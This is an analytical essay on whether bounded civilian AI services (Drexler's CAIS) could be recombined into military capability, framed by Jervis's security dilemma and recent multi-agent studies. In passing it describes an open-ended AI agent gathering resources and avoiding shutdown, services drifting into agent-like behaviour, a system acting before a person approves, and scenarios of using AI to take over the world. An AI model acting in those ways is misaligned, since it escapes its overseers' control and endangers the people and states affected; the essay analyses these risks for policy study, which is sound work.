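# Recomposability of narrow AI services into military capability

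## AI services, unified agents and the security dilemma

Recomposition means joining AI services that developers built for separate, usually civilian, tasks into a system with a different purpose. It matters to international security because the work of a modern economy overlaps with the work of an armed force. For example, a state's companies might run excellent AI services for designing aircraft and machinery, routing freight, defending bank and hospital networks against intruders, and planning large public projects. Even if the army commissioned none of these services, a rival government can see that the freight software could route ammunition, the network defense system could find holes in other countries' networks, and the design software could help develop military aircraft. The rival has to judge what military threat the services pose, possibly before anyone has combined them.

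The overlap extends to the work of governments, which want much the same AI capabilities as businesses. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI lists faster scientific discovery, better planning and coordination, and greater awareness of events among the capabilities that matter most to statecraft.

Some writers on AI safety propose building advanced AI as a large collection of limited services instead of one system that does everything, mainly to keep AI under human control. Even if this design achieves that, it may not reassure a rival government.

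### Services and agents

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a defined task, using bounded resources and time. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, treats services as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another piece of software. In the report's recurring example, translation, the system receives a text, returns the translated text, and is then finished. To translate very well, it might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, since people write about all of these. But if its developers optimize it for both quality and efficiency, any computation that does not improve the translation is waste. Such a system can therefore know a great deal about the world without pursuing any plan to change it.

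"Bounded" describes a service's job and budget, not its knowledge. This matters for recomposition because a service with a narrow job may rely on knowledge that would suit many other jobs.

A unified agent is a single AI system that pursues open-ended goals across many domains. An AI service asked for tonight's freight schedule produces it and stops. A unified agent told to keep the country supplied would have to work out for itself what to design, buy and protect, and its job would have no natural end. In the version Drexler criticizes, the agent also improves itself, so the same opaque system both develops new abilities and uses them.

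AI services and agents overlap. A self-driving car plans and acts like an agent, yet it can provide a bounded service by taking a passenger to an address. Drexler concedes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

### Comprehensive AI services

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is Drexler's model of how AI services could together provide general capability. It starts from AI research and development, which consists of tasks such as devising training methods, searching for good network designs, and testing the results. People do these tasks now, so if progress in AI allows machines to take over human tasks in general, it allows them to take over these too. By 2019, researchers had already used automated search to find better neural network designs. If this automation goes far enough, developing new services becomes one of the services that AI provides.

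The service that develops new services is a bundle of smaller ones. One component interprets what the client wants and asks for clarification, while others propose designs, build and test them, monitor the finished product in use, and upgrade it. A client who needs something that no existing service provides can order a new one, so the collection has no fixed limit on what it can do, although no single service does everything. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) says that the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) plays the same role as the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). CAIS therefore aims at the same range of abilities as a powerful agent but organizes them differently. The longer report lists computer hacking and military strategy, alongside translation and aircraft design, as services that developers could build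 as largely distinct systems.

Drexler offers the model mostly as a description of where AI development is heading and partly as advice to stay on that path. Much of the description has held up. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler reports that systems of many components have become dominant and that orchestration, the work of coordinating them, has become central. But many services now run on a shared foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, so a translator, a programmer and a planner may be the same model given different instructions. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that the breadth of such models makes it cheaper to convert civilian AI to military use and harder for states to tell the two uses apart.

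Narrow AI services can be recomposed into military capability because developers can reuse tested components, such as those for vision or for planning movements, in systems with new purposes. Drexler counts this reuse as an advantage, but the new purpose need not be peaceful. His report also accepts that people could combine services into complex agents, including unified ones, and remarks that "one person's service may be another person's threat", with military security among the examples. Its preface suggests that the problem of what AI systems might choose to do is relatively tractable. That leaves the problem of what people might choose to do with them, which is more pressing for a rival government.

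### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how a state can unintentionally frighten its neighbors, since many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. This is mostly not a problem in domestic life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening law-abiding people. Britain between the world wars, however, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The British prime minister professed goodwill toward Japan, but that did not change what the navy could do. AI services extend the idea slightly, since a state may worry its neighbors by taking a step meant to make itself richer.

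The security dilemma arises because no authority can hold states to their promises. Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to show the effect. Every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit, but the stag escapes if anyone leaves his post, so a hunter who doubts the others goes after the rabbit. States face a further difficulty because a government content with the status quo cannot bind its successors. Even a rival that believes a state's AI services serve civilian purposes today has to consider how the next government might use them.

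Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that applies this reasoning to railways, which carry grain as readily as soldiers. It compared British and Russian lines toward Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a "defensive advantage" if only it built, and Russia would gain an "offensive advantage" if only Russia built. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be neither better nor worse off. The balance therefore favored building. Jervis observes that the memorandum omits the possibility that neither side would build.

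For Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. This variable has two parts. One is the cost of offsetting an opponent's spending, which governs arms races. If, to use invented numbers, 50 cents of new defense cancels a dollar of new offense, and each side answers the other's last increase at that rate, an increase of $100 million draws a response of $50 million, then $25 million, and the total levels off at $200 million. If offsetting each dollar takes a dollar or more, the total never levels off. The other part is whether striking first gives a side an advantage with the forces already in place, which governs crises. When it does, a government that merely expects war has a reason to start it.

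The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive from defensive weapons and policies. If they can, Jervis expects that peaceful states can recognize one another, aggressors give warning when they acquire the means of attack, and governments can agree to ban those means. He also notes that new transport facilities alarm others more when they have no commercial value, because only a military purpose then explains them. An AI service with millions of paying customers has a real commercial purpose, but outsiders cannot tell from that purpose what else the service could do.

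At the disarmament talks between the world wars, many diplomats tried and failed to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly one or the other, even if no fine line separated the two. Jervis largely agrees with Simon. Fortifications, for example, cannot occupy a neighbor's land. But anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they must wait for the enemy to come to them. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover its troops. The effect of a defensive weapon therefore depends partly on the forces it is used with, which is similar to the worry about AI services.

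Putting the two variables together gives four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive postures** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; aggressors give warning | Doubly stable |

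In the doubly dangerous situation, peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have the same reason to use them early. Jervis finds no perfect historical case but thinks Europe before 1914 strongly resembled it. Most of history looks more like the situation to its right in the table, where defense is stronger but the arms still look alike. A government there cannot infer a neighbor's intentions from the kind of weapons it buys, so it looks at the quantity. This can mislead, because frightened states also arm heavily, but the government can usually react slowly without much risk.

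Where offense is stronger but offensive and defensive arms can be distinguished, peaceful states can show their intentions by buying defensive arms, then wait for warning of aggression. This fails if the advantage of attacking becomes so large that even a peaceful state would rather strike first than risk being attacked. In the doubly stable situation, where defense is stronger and the arms can be distinguished, no peaceful state has a reason to buy offensive arms.

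Jervis's example of double stability is Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century, as it would have been if its leaders had understood their weapons. Trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favored the defender, but general staffs planned to win quickly by attacking. The same years therefore belong in one corner of the table if judged by the weapons, and in the opposite corner if judged by what governments believed about them. Governments acted on those beliefs in 1914, and a rival assessing foreign AI will likewise act on its own estimate, right or wrong.

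Drexler's later essay *Coercive Cooperation* cites Jervis as a foundation for the argument that AI could make strong, verifiable defenses possible on a large scale. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, another later essay, Drexler adds that a lasting escape from the dilemma would require confidence that defenses can work and verification that others are not preparing to strike. Dividing AI into services does not provide either by itself. It also leaves outsiders with the problem of telling whether a service is being put to civilian or military use, which they must solve before they can ask Jervis's question of whether the military use is for attack.

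### Who does the assembling

Recomposition raises two different worries. One is that the state that built the services will reassemble them. It has the models, the data and the engineers, and it may be able to order its companies to cooperate. The other is that a rival will assemble services that it can buy, copy or download. This is easier with software than it was with earlier skills because, as Drexler points out, each person has to learn a skill afresh, whereas a trained system's competence can be downloaded. A state that sells planning and design services abroad, or publishes the models behind them, may be equipping a government it fears.

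Both worries matter, but reassurance mainly concerns reassembly by the builder. To reassure a rival, a government has to persuade it about the government's own future conduct, and what others might download is only indirectly relevant to that. Open access could even ease the rival's fear, since both sides would then have many of the same parts, but it could also give the builder a new fear.

The disputed claim is that a state will look less threatening to its rivals if it builds its AI as many separate, bounded services than if it builds a unified agent of similar ability. The counterclaim is that the state could combine civilian services for design, logistics, cyber operations and planning into a military system, so rivals will respond to what it could assemble, regardless of how it has divided the work.

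## Why separate services might look less threatening than a unified agent

A government that builds its AI as separate services could offer its rivals four reasons not to worry:

1. No single system seeks power, so no machine will escape its owner's control and threaten other countries.
2. People keep the strategic decisions, so a rival still faces a government that it can bargain with and deter.
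3. Each service has a bounded task, so inspectors can examine the services one at a time.
4. Nobody is visibly building a machine to run the world, so rivals have no such project to stop.

If all four hold, a rival should find the services less alarming than a unified agent of similar ability.

Most of the material for this argument comes from Drexler's 2019 report, but his main claim there is that services are safer to control than an agent. He discusses the reactions of other powers only briefly, mostly in connection with an agent that tries to take over the world. The inference that services would also frighten a rival less is therefore partly a reconstruction, as are the clauses about rivals in the list above.

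### A machine that escapes its owner

An agent with open-ended goals has reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since both help with almost any goal. If its owner loses control, neighboring countries may be in as much danger as the owner. A bounded service, such as the freight planner, has no such reasons to gather resources or avoid being shut down.

Building separate services instead of a unified agent offers real reassurance about only one danger, that AI systems will improve themselves far beyond human ability and prove impossible to control. *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), a briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists, treats this separately from the risk that crises will escalate between militaries that use many different AI tools. Building services does little to reduce that second risk, because the militaries' tools are already much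 like services.

Drexler does not rule out loss of control even with separate services. Services that interact closely could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he calls for further study of how to avoid this. He also thinks someone will probably use services to build a unified agent unless others actively prevent it. But he argues that very capable services could exist before such agents do, which would give governments time to prepare. An agent that appeared in a well-prepared world would face defenders with far greater resources. A rival can therefore be somewhat reassured while the builder keeps to separate services.

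### People in charge of strategy

Drexler expects AI to take over some military decisions. Computers react faster than people when steering vehicles or launching defensive missiles, and a side that gives up this advantage may lose. But he thinks quality matters more than speed in high-level strategy. A system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose among them by instinct. Leaders would therefore gain little and take on growing risks by handing over the largest decisions. Drexler expects them to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

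A rival should value this. A government that makes its own choices can negotiate, and the prospect of retaliation can restrain it.

However, a person can make a strategic decision long before a machine carries it out. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for a swift, overwhelming counterstrike. He uses it to show that slow deliberation is compatible with fast action, but it also shows how much a government can delegate in advance. He adds that leaders could approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances.

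Suppose two navies each give AI control of their missile defenses and electronic jamming, because a human operator would react too late. A misread radar signal could then start a serious battle before either government has considered its options. If automating slightly more gives a navy an edge, each also has a reason to automate further. Drexler thinks events that call for an entirely new strategy at machine speed will be rare, particularly if leaders have already taken good advice from AI. He may be right, but those rare events are the ones a rival worries about most.

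Human control can also make a government more formidable. In a 2018 talk, Drexler imagined leaders who use AI to project military power. They tell the system how to weigh damage to the opposing forces against civilian deaths and international opinion, and it returns several excellent plans. Drexler chose this example because it is a hard case. The leaders remain in charge throughout, but that does not make the country they are planning to attack any safer.

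### Inspecting services one at a time

Dividing AI into services makes the parts easier to examine. Drexler describes research and development as a process whose component tasks can be inspected. People may understand what the larger system does with a neural network even when nobody can interpret the network's inner workings. Separate services also make it natural to bring in independent reviewers, and testers who attack a system to find its faults. This helps a developer or a domestic regulator, but a foreign government normally has no access to the services to inspect them.

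Even inspectors with access could not settle the matter, because a bounded task can be military. Ranking the radar stations on a stretch of coast by importance is a bounded task, and so is planning a missile route that avoids them. Drexler says in the 2018 talk that services include carrying out tactics and planning strategy. An inspector could confirm that every AI service in a country stops when its job is done and still not know which jobs were military. The inspector would also learn little about what the services could do together, which matters because some services in CAIS exist to coordinate others.

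Drexler notes in his 2019 report that policymakers might want to divide complementary capabilities among several organizations, which could make the organizations more transparent to each other and more interdependent. He does not apply the idea to rival states. If states divided services this way, a country that relied on a foreign partner for an essential service would find it harder to use the combined services against that partner, but it would also have a strong reason to build its own replacement.

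### A project to run the world

The last reason is the only one where Drexler directly discusses how other powers would respond. Some writers on AI safety have imagined a powerful agent that takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. Drexler thinks people could not agree on how to define those values and would not trust any system to act on them. He also thinks an open or secret attempt to take control would probably provoke "effective, preemptive opposition from powerful actors".

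In the talk, Drexler argues that any plan to take over the world includes overthrowing the government of China. The plan would have to work the first time, because a credible attempt that failed would bring retaliation, and the planner would not know what surveillance or AI China had. He concludes that an intelligent system would not recommend trying.

A state that builds services for translation, freight and engineering makes no such attempt, so on this reasoning it should not provoke the same opposition. But the absence of a visible project can reassure a rival only if the rival would expect to see a real one. Drexler thinks people will understand sooner than AI systems how to get away with things while intelligence agencies are watching, which is partly why he worries more about human decision makers than about high-level AI. A government using services to prepare for conquest might therefore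 be harder to detect than an agent with the same aim.

An audience member asked Drexler whether a state could take over the world using "just the services". He replied "Maybe so", since services include strategic planning and the tactical execution of plans, but said the attempt would obviously be very risky against others with comparable technology. That risk might deter a state from trying, but it does not show that services are too weak for the purpose.

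Other writers expect rivals to react to how capable a country's AI is, even if nobody has announced a plan to rule the world. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. The three writers argue that countries will therefore use cyberattacks on data centers, or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure, to stop one another from racing toward it.

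That definition does not require the system to be a unified agent. A complete collection of AI services would cover the same domains and run in the same kind of data center. Rivals would have little reason to accept a government's distinction between a thousand modest tools and one superintelligence if the tools together gave that government the same advantage.

Governments also state their ambitions openly. A report on military AI from Harvard's Belfer Center quotes Donald Trump's declaration that the United States will do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". This is much milder than a plan to rule the world, but a rival that hears it will not be thinking mainly about whether American AI is built as separate services or a unified agent.

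### Fear of the machine and fear of its owner

The argument that separate services are less threatening best answers the fear that a machine will act against everyone's wishes, including its owner's. A rival may also fear that the machine will do exactly what its owner wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* focuses on this second fear and excludes every scenario in which AI clearly defies its operators. The remaining scenarios include unusually destructive wars and expansionist totalitarian states, which it describes as direct routes to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

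Making AI easier to control could even increase rivals' fear of its owner. A general who suspects that an AI system might misbehave has a reason to keep it out of a war. That reason disappears if the system is a set of reliable services that stop when told to. Better control would then make accidents less likely but deliberate use more attractive. Which effect a rival considers larger probably depends on how hostile it believes the owner to be.

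Drexler concedes most of this. He describes AI services as neutral in their possible uses and says they could give more power to people who already intend harm, but could also help others detect and resist those people. He adds that one person's service may be another's threat, a remark about disruption that nobody intends maliciously. He observes that both the disruptors and the disrupted may have legitimate interests, which makes any remedy a political question. Two peaceful states in a security dilemma are in much the same position.

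Drexler also accepts that AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader might pull far ahead of the country in second place, and a large lead in technology development, strategic planning or hacking could let it shape what happens to everyone else. Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". Supercapabilities are abilities that are enormous by today's standards, and many states could have them at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "superpowers" for abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of the world combined, so only one actor can hold a given superpower.

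A state could acquire a superpower without building a unified agent, because a superpower depends on how abilities are distributed. Suppose a country discovers a much more efficient chip for running neural networks and keeps the design secret. Its rivals might have the same software but lack the hardware to run it at the same scale. Even if every system in the leading country were a bounded service under human direction, its rivals would still have good reason to be afraid.

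Drexler later argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "Someone having vast resources doesn't threaten you; someone using resources against you does". Resources do harm only when they are used, but a government cannot wait for harm before it begins to prepare. Drexler (2018) had explained earlier, in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that people object to others having great resources and security because these tend to be used at their expense. A rival government cares about how resources are used, but it can observe mostly who has them, and past experience gives it reason to connect the two.

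The later essay argues that AI-driven abundance could weaken the motive to fight over resources, but says this does not provide security, which still requires credible defenses and verification. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds in a note that verification may not be strictly necessary, because deterrence has kept nuclear rivals at peace without it. But deterrence is fragile and can fail catastrophically, so Drexler prefers defense.

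The 2019 report had already identified the obstacle that defenses can support an attack, as in Jervis's example of anti-aircraft missiles, and that deterrence itself relies on offensive weapons. Drexler suggests that advanced AI services could help by providing security that is impartial and truly defensive. Teams of AI systems would first compete to design attacks and defenses in simulations biased in the attackers' favor. Governments would then deploy the successful defenses before anyone needed them. Continuing surveillance would gather enough information to establish a reliable upper bound on the physical threat any untrusted actor could pose, and security forces would have ample means to respond.

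In the short essay *Take 6*, Charlie Steiner objects to what such a system would do to the people living under it. Steiner argues that a stable defense against new threats would probably require governments to stop people from freely building AI and to restrict their access to the most powerful systems. In Steiner's view, those now in power would control the services and use them to stay in power, with "complete surveillance and control". When a reader asked why this applied to CAIS in particular, Steiner agreed that the objection was not very specific to CAIS.

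The objection also applies between states. A surveillance network that could limit every country's capabilities would collect a great deal of information about every country's armed forces. If one government ran it, the others would have a new reason to fear that government, even if each part of the network was a bounded service and people made all the important decisions. Drexler specifies that the security services should be impartial but sets aside how rival governments would come to accept them.

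## How separate AI services are combined into a larger system

How much a rival should worry about recomposition depends partly on how hard the services are to join. In CAIS, developers routinely join them. Drexler argues that advanced AI systems are structured because developers build them from components, and that it is misleading to picture them as one all-purpose system cut into pieces. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and speech interpretation. Drexler expects the same principle to apply to tasks as large as designing and managing a space transportation system under human direction.

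Drexler's fullest example is engineering design. One component talks with the client and turns words and sketches into an informal description. Another turns that description into technical specifications. The core of the system then proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. It repeats this cycle and stores useful results in a library for later jobs. Human engineers organize their work in much the same way. People review the designs throughout, which Drexler considers valuable because it helps clients get what they want.

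Suppose a relief agency wants to set up and supply a temporary hospital after an earthquake, using services that several companies sell. Assembling the services takes seven steps, which overlap in practice.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the job | A goal, a deadline and a budget | A list of tasks and their order | The tasks depend on each other too closely to separate |
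| Match tasks to services | Task descriptions and a catalog of services | A service for each task, or a gap | A service with a similar description does something different |
| Connect interfaces | Services with different input and output formats | Services that can exchange requests and results | The receiving service misreads an order |
| Share data and state | Each service's results so far | A common, current record of the job | Services work from different versions of the facts |
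| Check outputs | Draft results | Accepted results, and work to redo | The checker has the same blind spot as the service |
| Build missing services | The gaps left by matching | New or retrained services | Nobody has the data to train or test them |
| Assign authority to act | A checked plan | Permission to spend, move or change something | The system acts before the responsible person approves |

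### Dividing the job

The orchestration layer, the software that runs the whole job, first breaks the job into tasks. For the hospital, these might be adapting a building design, ordering equipment, routing trucks and protecting patient records. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a similar division for a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyze trends. An orchestrator agent then combines their work into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

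Some jobs are hard to divide usefully among AI agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave agents crafting tasks from the video game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Assigning agents to the first two jobs was pointless, since looking up the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the inventory.

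### Matching tasks to services

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services cover larger regions, and the uncovered regions represent services that nobody has built yet.

Each task and each service has a position given by a list of numbers, called a vector. Software can compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which means multiplying them number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the vectors' lengths. With the positive numbers used here, a result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

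In an invented example, four numbers describe how much a task involves moving goods, designing structures, protecting networks and coping with an opponent. Supplying the hospital might be (4, 1, 0, 0) and a freight planner (5, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 20. The lengths of the two vectors are √17, or about 4.12, and 5, so the similarity is 20 divided by 20.6, or 0.97. Supplying an army camp might be (4, 1, 0, 3), because somebody may try to stop the trucks.

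| Service | Vector | Similarity to supplying the hospital | Similarity to supplying the army camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight planner | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Building design | (1, 5, 0, 0) | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Network security | (0, 0, 4, 3) | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The freight planner is the best match for both jobs, although it suits the camp less well. The whole difference comes from the fourth number, which records whether a task involves an opponent. Without it, the two supply jobs would look identical, the planner would score 0.97 on both, and the army would get a schedule that didn't account for its enemy.

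Real systems learn their vectors from data, and each vector contains tens to thousands of numbers. Searching a large catalog is a minor obstacle. Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 nearest neighbors among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, which the Chinese company Alibaba has used to recommend products.

Language models can also choose services by reading short descriptions of them, but this becomes harder as the catalog grows. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) asked models to pick the right skill from a library. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similar descriptions caused much of the decline. With 20 clearly different skills the models made no mistakes, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30% when half of the skills were near-duplicates of the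 others, such as computing an average instead of a sum. Li used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models, and even they chose better when the skills were sorted into categories. Still, a civilian freight service and its military counterpart would be near-duplicates of the kind that caused these errors.

### Connecting services and sharing information

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an agent with a tool, so 20 agents and 50 tools could need 1,000 connectors. If everyone follows a shared format, 70 adapters are enough, one for each agent and each tool. The most widely used format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which lets agents call outside tools and data sources. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents hand work to one another. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for linking agents to laboratory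 instruments, explains that each agent publishes a card listing its skills, A2A routes a task to the right specialist agent, and that agent uses its tools through MCP.

These connectors have spread quickly. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents, about 15 months after the launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Anthropic has since donated MCP to an industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, and A2A moved there in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). In October the foundation counted 305 member organizations, including China's Ant Group (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Companies in rival countries are thus adopting the same standards, which should make it easier for either country to connect to services from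 the other.

Services that share a format can still misinterpret each other. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, built a customer-service team in which an orchestrator gave orders to an agent that controlled the database. The orchestrator did not have the specifications of the database tools, so about three quarters of its orders to change records were not carried out exactly as written.

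Security is another weakness. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early internet's designers assumed a small community of trusted users, and that adding protection later was slow and expensive. They warn that designers of agent protocols could repeat the mistake. An army that relied on civilian connectors would inherit their flaws, and its opponent could study the same public specifications.

The services also need a common record of the job. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the latest version of MCP as stateless, meaning the protocol does not depend on a server storing information from earlier requests. The orchestration layer or a shared database therefore has to keep the record. *LAP* adds that none of these protocols models the physical world. If a truck breaks down, the system will keep including it in plans until a person or a sensor reports the fault.

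Sharing information can give the combined system knowledge that no single service had, if the services hold different evidence. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that discussion among agents cannot add information if they all start with the same evidence, although it may give them more time to think. But suppose three agents each hold a 0 or a 1, chosen at random, and the question is whether the total is odd or even. Two agents who pool their numbers can still only guess, while all three can work out the answer. Freight records, building plans and network logs might sometimes combine in this way.

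The agents still have to use what they learn from each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the clues to a set of four-option multiple-choice puzzles among several agents. The agents did better than a method that pooled independent answers and used fewer resources, but worse than random guessing.

### Checking results and giving permission

A mistake in one service can spread to the rest. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and software merely joined their outputs, compared with 4.4-fold when an orchestrator reviewed the results first. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused during the tasks. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

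Adding a checker does not always help. The policy advisor in Yang and Shi's team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team with a planner, an executor and a critic only matched a single agent, even when given two to three times as much compute. A checker that runs on the same model as the service it reviews may also make the same mistakes.

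If no existing service fits a task, Drexler suggests that developers retrain a close match or use a service that trains new ones on demand. If neither works, he suggests using broader AI research systems to search for new designs and training methods, which takes longer and costs more. AI already does much of the simpler work of building connectors. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. This is stronger evidence that AI can help join existing software than that it can train a new service from scratch.

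The last step is to decide who may act on the result. The same study found that tools that change something, as opposed to observing or reasoning, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined five protocols in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* and found that none defines when a decision must go to a person, and that they support audits only partially at best. They also found no provision for voting or recording dissent, though an army with a chain of command would have little need for either. It would still have to write its own rules for approving actions and keeping records.

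### From a hospital to a military deployment

Suppose a government uses the civilian design, freight, network security and planning services to send soldiers to a distant base and keep them supplied. Some of these services would transfer to military use more easily than others.

| Service | Carries over unchanged | Needs new data | Has no civilian counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Buildings, water and power for a large camp | Sizes and weights of military equipment | Judging how much protection against attack is enough |
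| Freight | Loading, routing and scheduling | Army stocks, rates of use, and local roads and ports | Supplying a force while an enemy tries to stop the deliveries |
| Network security | Finding and repairing flaws in one's own systems | Details of military networks and equipment | Deciding whether to disrupt another country's systems |
| Planning | Ordering tasks, tracking delays and preparing alternatives | Which units are ready, and when | Anticipating an enemy commander and weighing the risk to lives |

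Once joined, the services can adjust their plans to one another, which the table does not show. Suppose the planning service schedules 3,000 soldiers to be in place by a certain date, but the freight service calculates that the port can handle supplies for only 2,000. The planning service can then delay some arrivals, and the design service can resize the camp to match. Staff officers already make such adjustments through meetings and messages, but an orchestration layer could make them much faster. Armed forces are already buying software of this general kind, such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System.

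The entries that need new data mostly describe things the government's own army already knows. The state that built the services can therefore fill these gaps far more easily than a foreign buyer, so reassembly by that state is the more realistic worry. Nearly all the missing pieces involve an enemy or the decision to use force, and civilian experience provides few examples of either. Even a complete plan depends on forces, wartime data and doctrine.

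The assembled system would do the work of a logistics staff. It would be as useful for a peacekeeping mission as for an invasion.

### What a group of services adds

In the deployment example, each service does roughly the job it did before, but Tomašev and colleagues think that groups of agents could gain much broader abilities. They suggest that artificial general intelligence, which they define as the ability to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear in a network of narrower agents. They call this possibility "patchwork AGI". People might still do specialized or physical tasks for the network, even if the agents set the goals. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this ability, so Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

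One hypothesis is that a system of combined AI services could become more capable gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing work and choosing tools. The sudden change matters more for recomposition, because one new piece of software could make services that had stayed the same for years far more useful to a country's army. Experiments so far give the hypothesis mixed support.

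Kim and colleagues report the strongest result in favor of agent teams. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team design and test, using the same tools and instructions and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, a centrally coordinated team whose members could search different sources at the same time scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for one agent. On the Minecraft tasks, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which scored 56.8%. Agents working independently scored 17.0%. A military deployment includes both kinds of work. Agents could survey ports and suppliers in parallel, but they would have to wait for cargo to arrive before loading a ship.

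Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. If the rule holds, teams should become less useful as models improve. Yang and Shi tested it on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations and found no sign that teams helped weaker agents either. On average, the teams scored 28 percentage points lower than single agents. Where the rule predicted a benefit, the team at best matched the single agent after the limit on computing was lifted, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. But these were the teams whose orchestrator could not see the database tools, so the result is weak evidence about well-built teams.

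Much of the advantage that other studies report for teams of agents comes from extra computing. *PACE* shows this with data from Choi and colleagues (2025). On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote among five separate answers, with no discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. Across nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single-agent methods that used repeated answers or a matched budget.

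Other work from 2026 also found limits to the benefits of combining agents. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found that automatically designed teams did worse than this kind of voting while costing up to ten times as much. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported that performance rose and then fell as the team grew, while the number of tokens increased with the square of its size. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget. Their theory predicts that teams become competitive when one agent cannot make good use of all the information it is given.

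Most of these experiments split one model into several roles and gave every role much the same information. A government that joined freight records, engineering data and network logs would be pooling different information, and *PACE* allows for a real gain in that case. The disappointing results therefore show that adding agents does not create ability by itself, but they do not show that recomposition would fail. They also suggest a simpler method: giving all the data and tools to one strong model instead of a team.

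### One model behind many services

Adapting a shared foundation model to each task was hardly an option when Drexler wrote his report in 2019, so it was natural to imagine developers training a separate system for each one. With a shared model, developers pay the large expense once, and each adaptation is cheap. If, for illustration, the model costs $10 billion and each adaptation costs $10 million, the hundredth civilian service costs only $10 million, and so does the first military one, provided that the army has suitable data.

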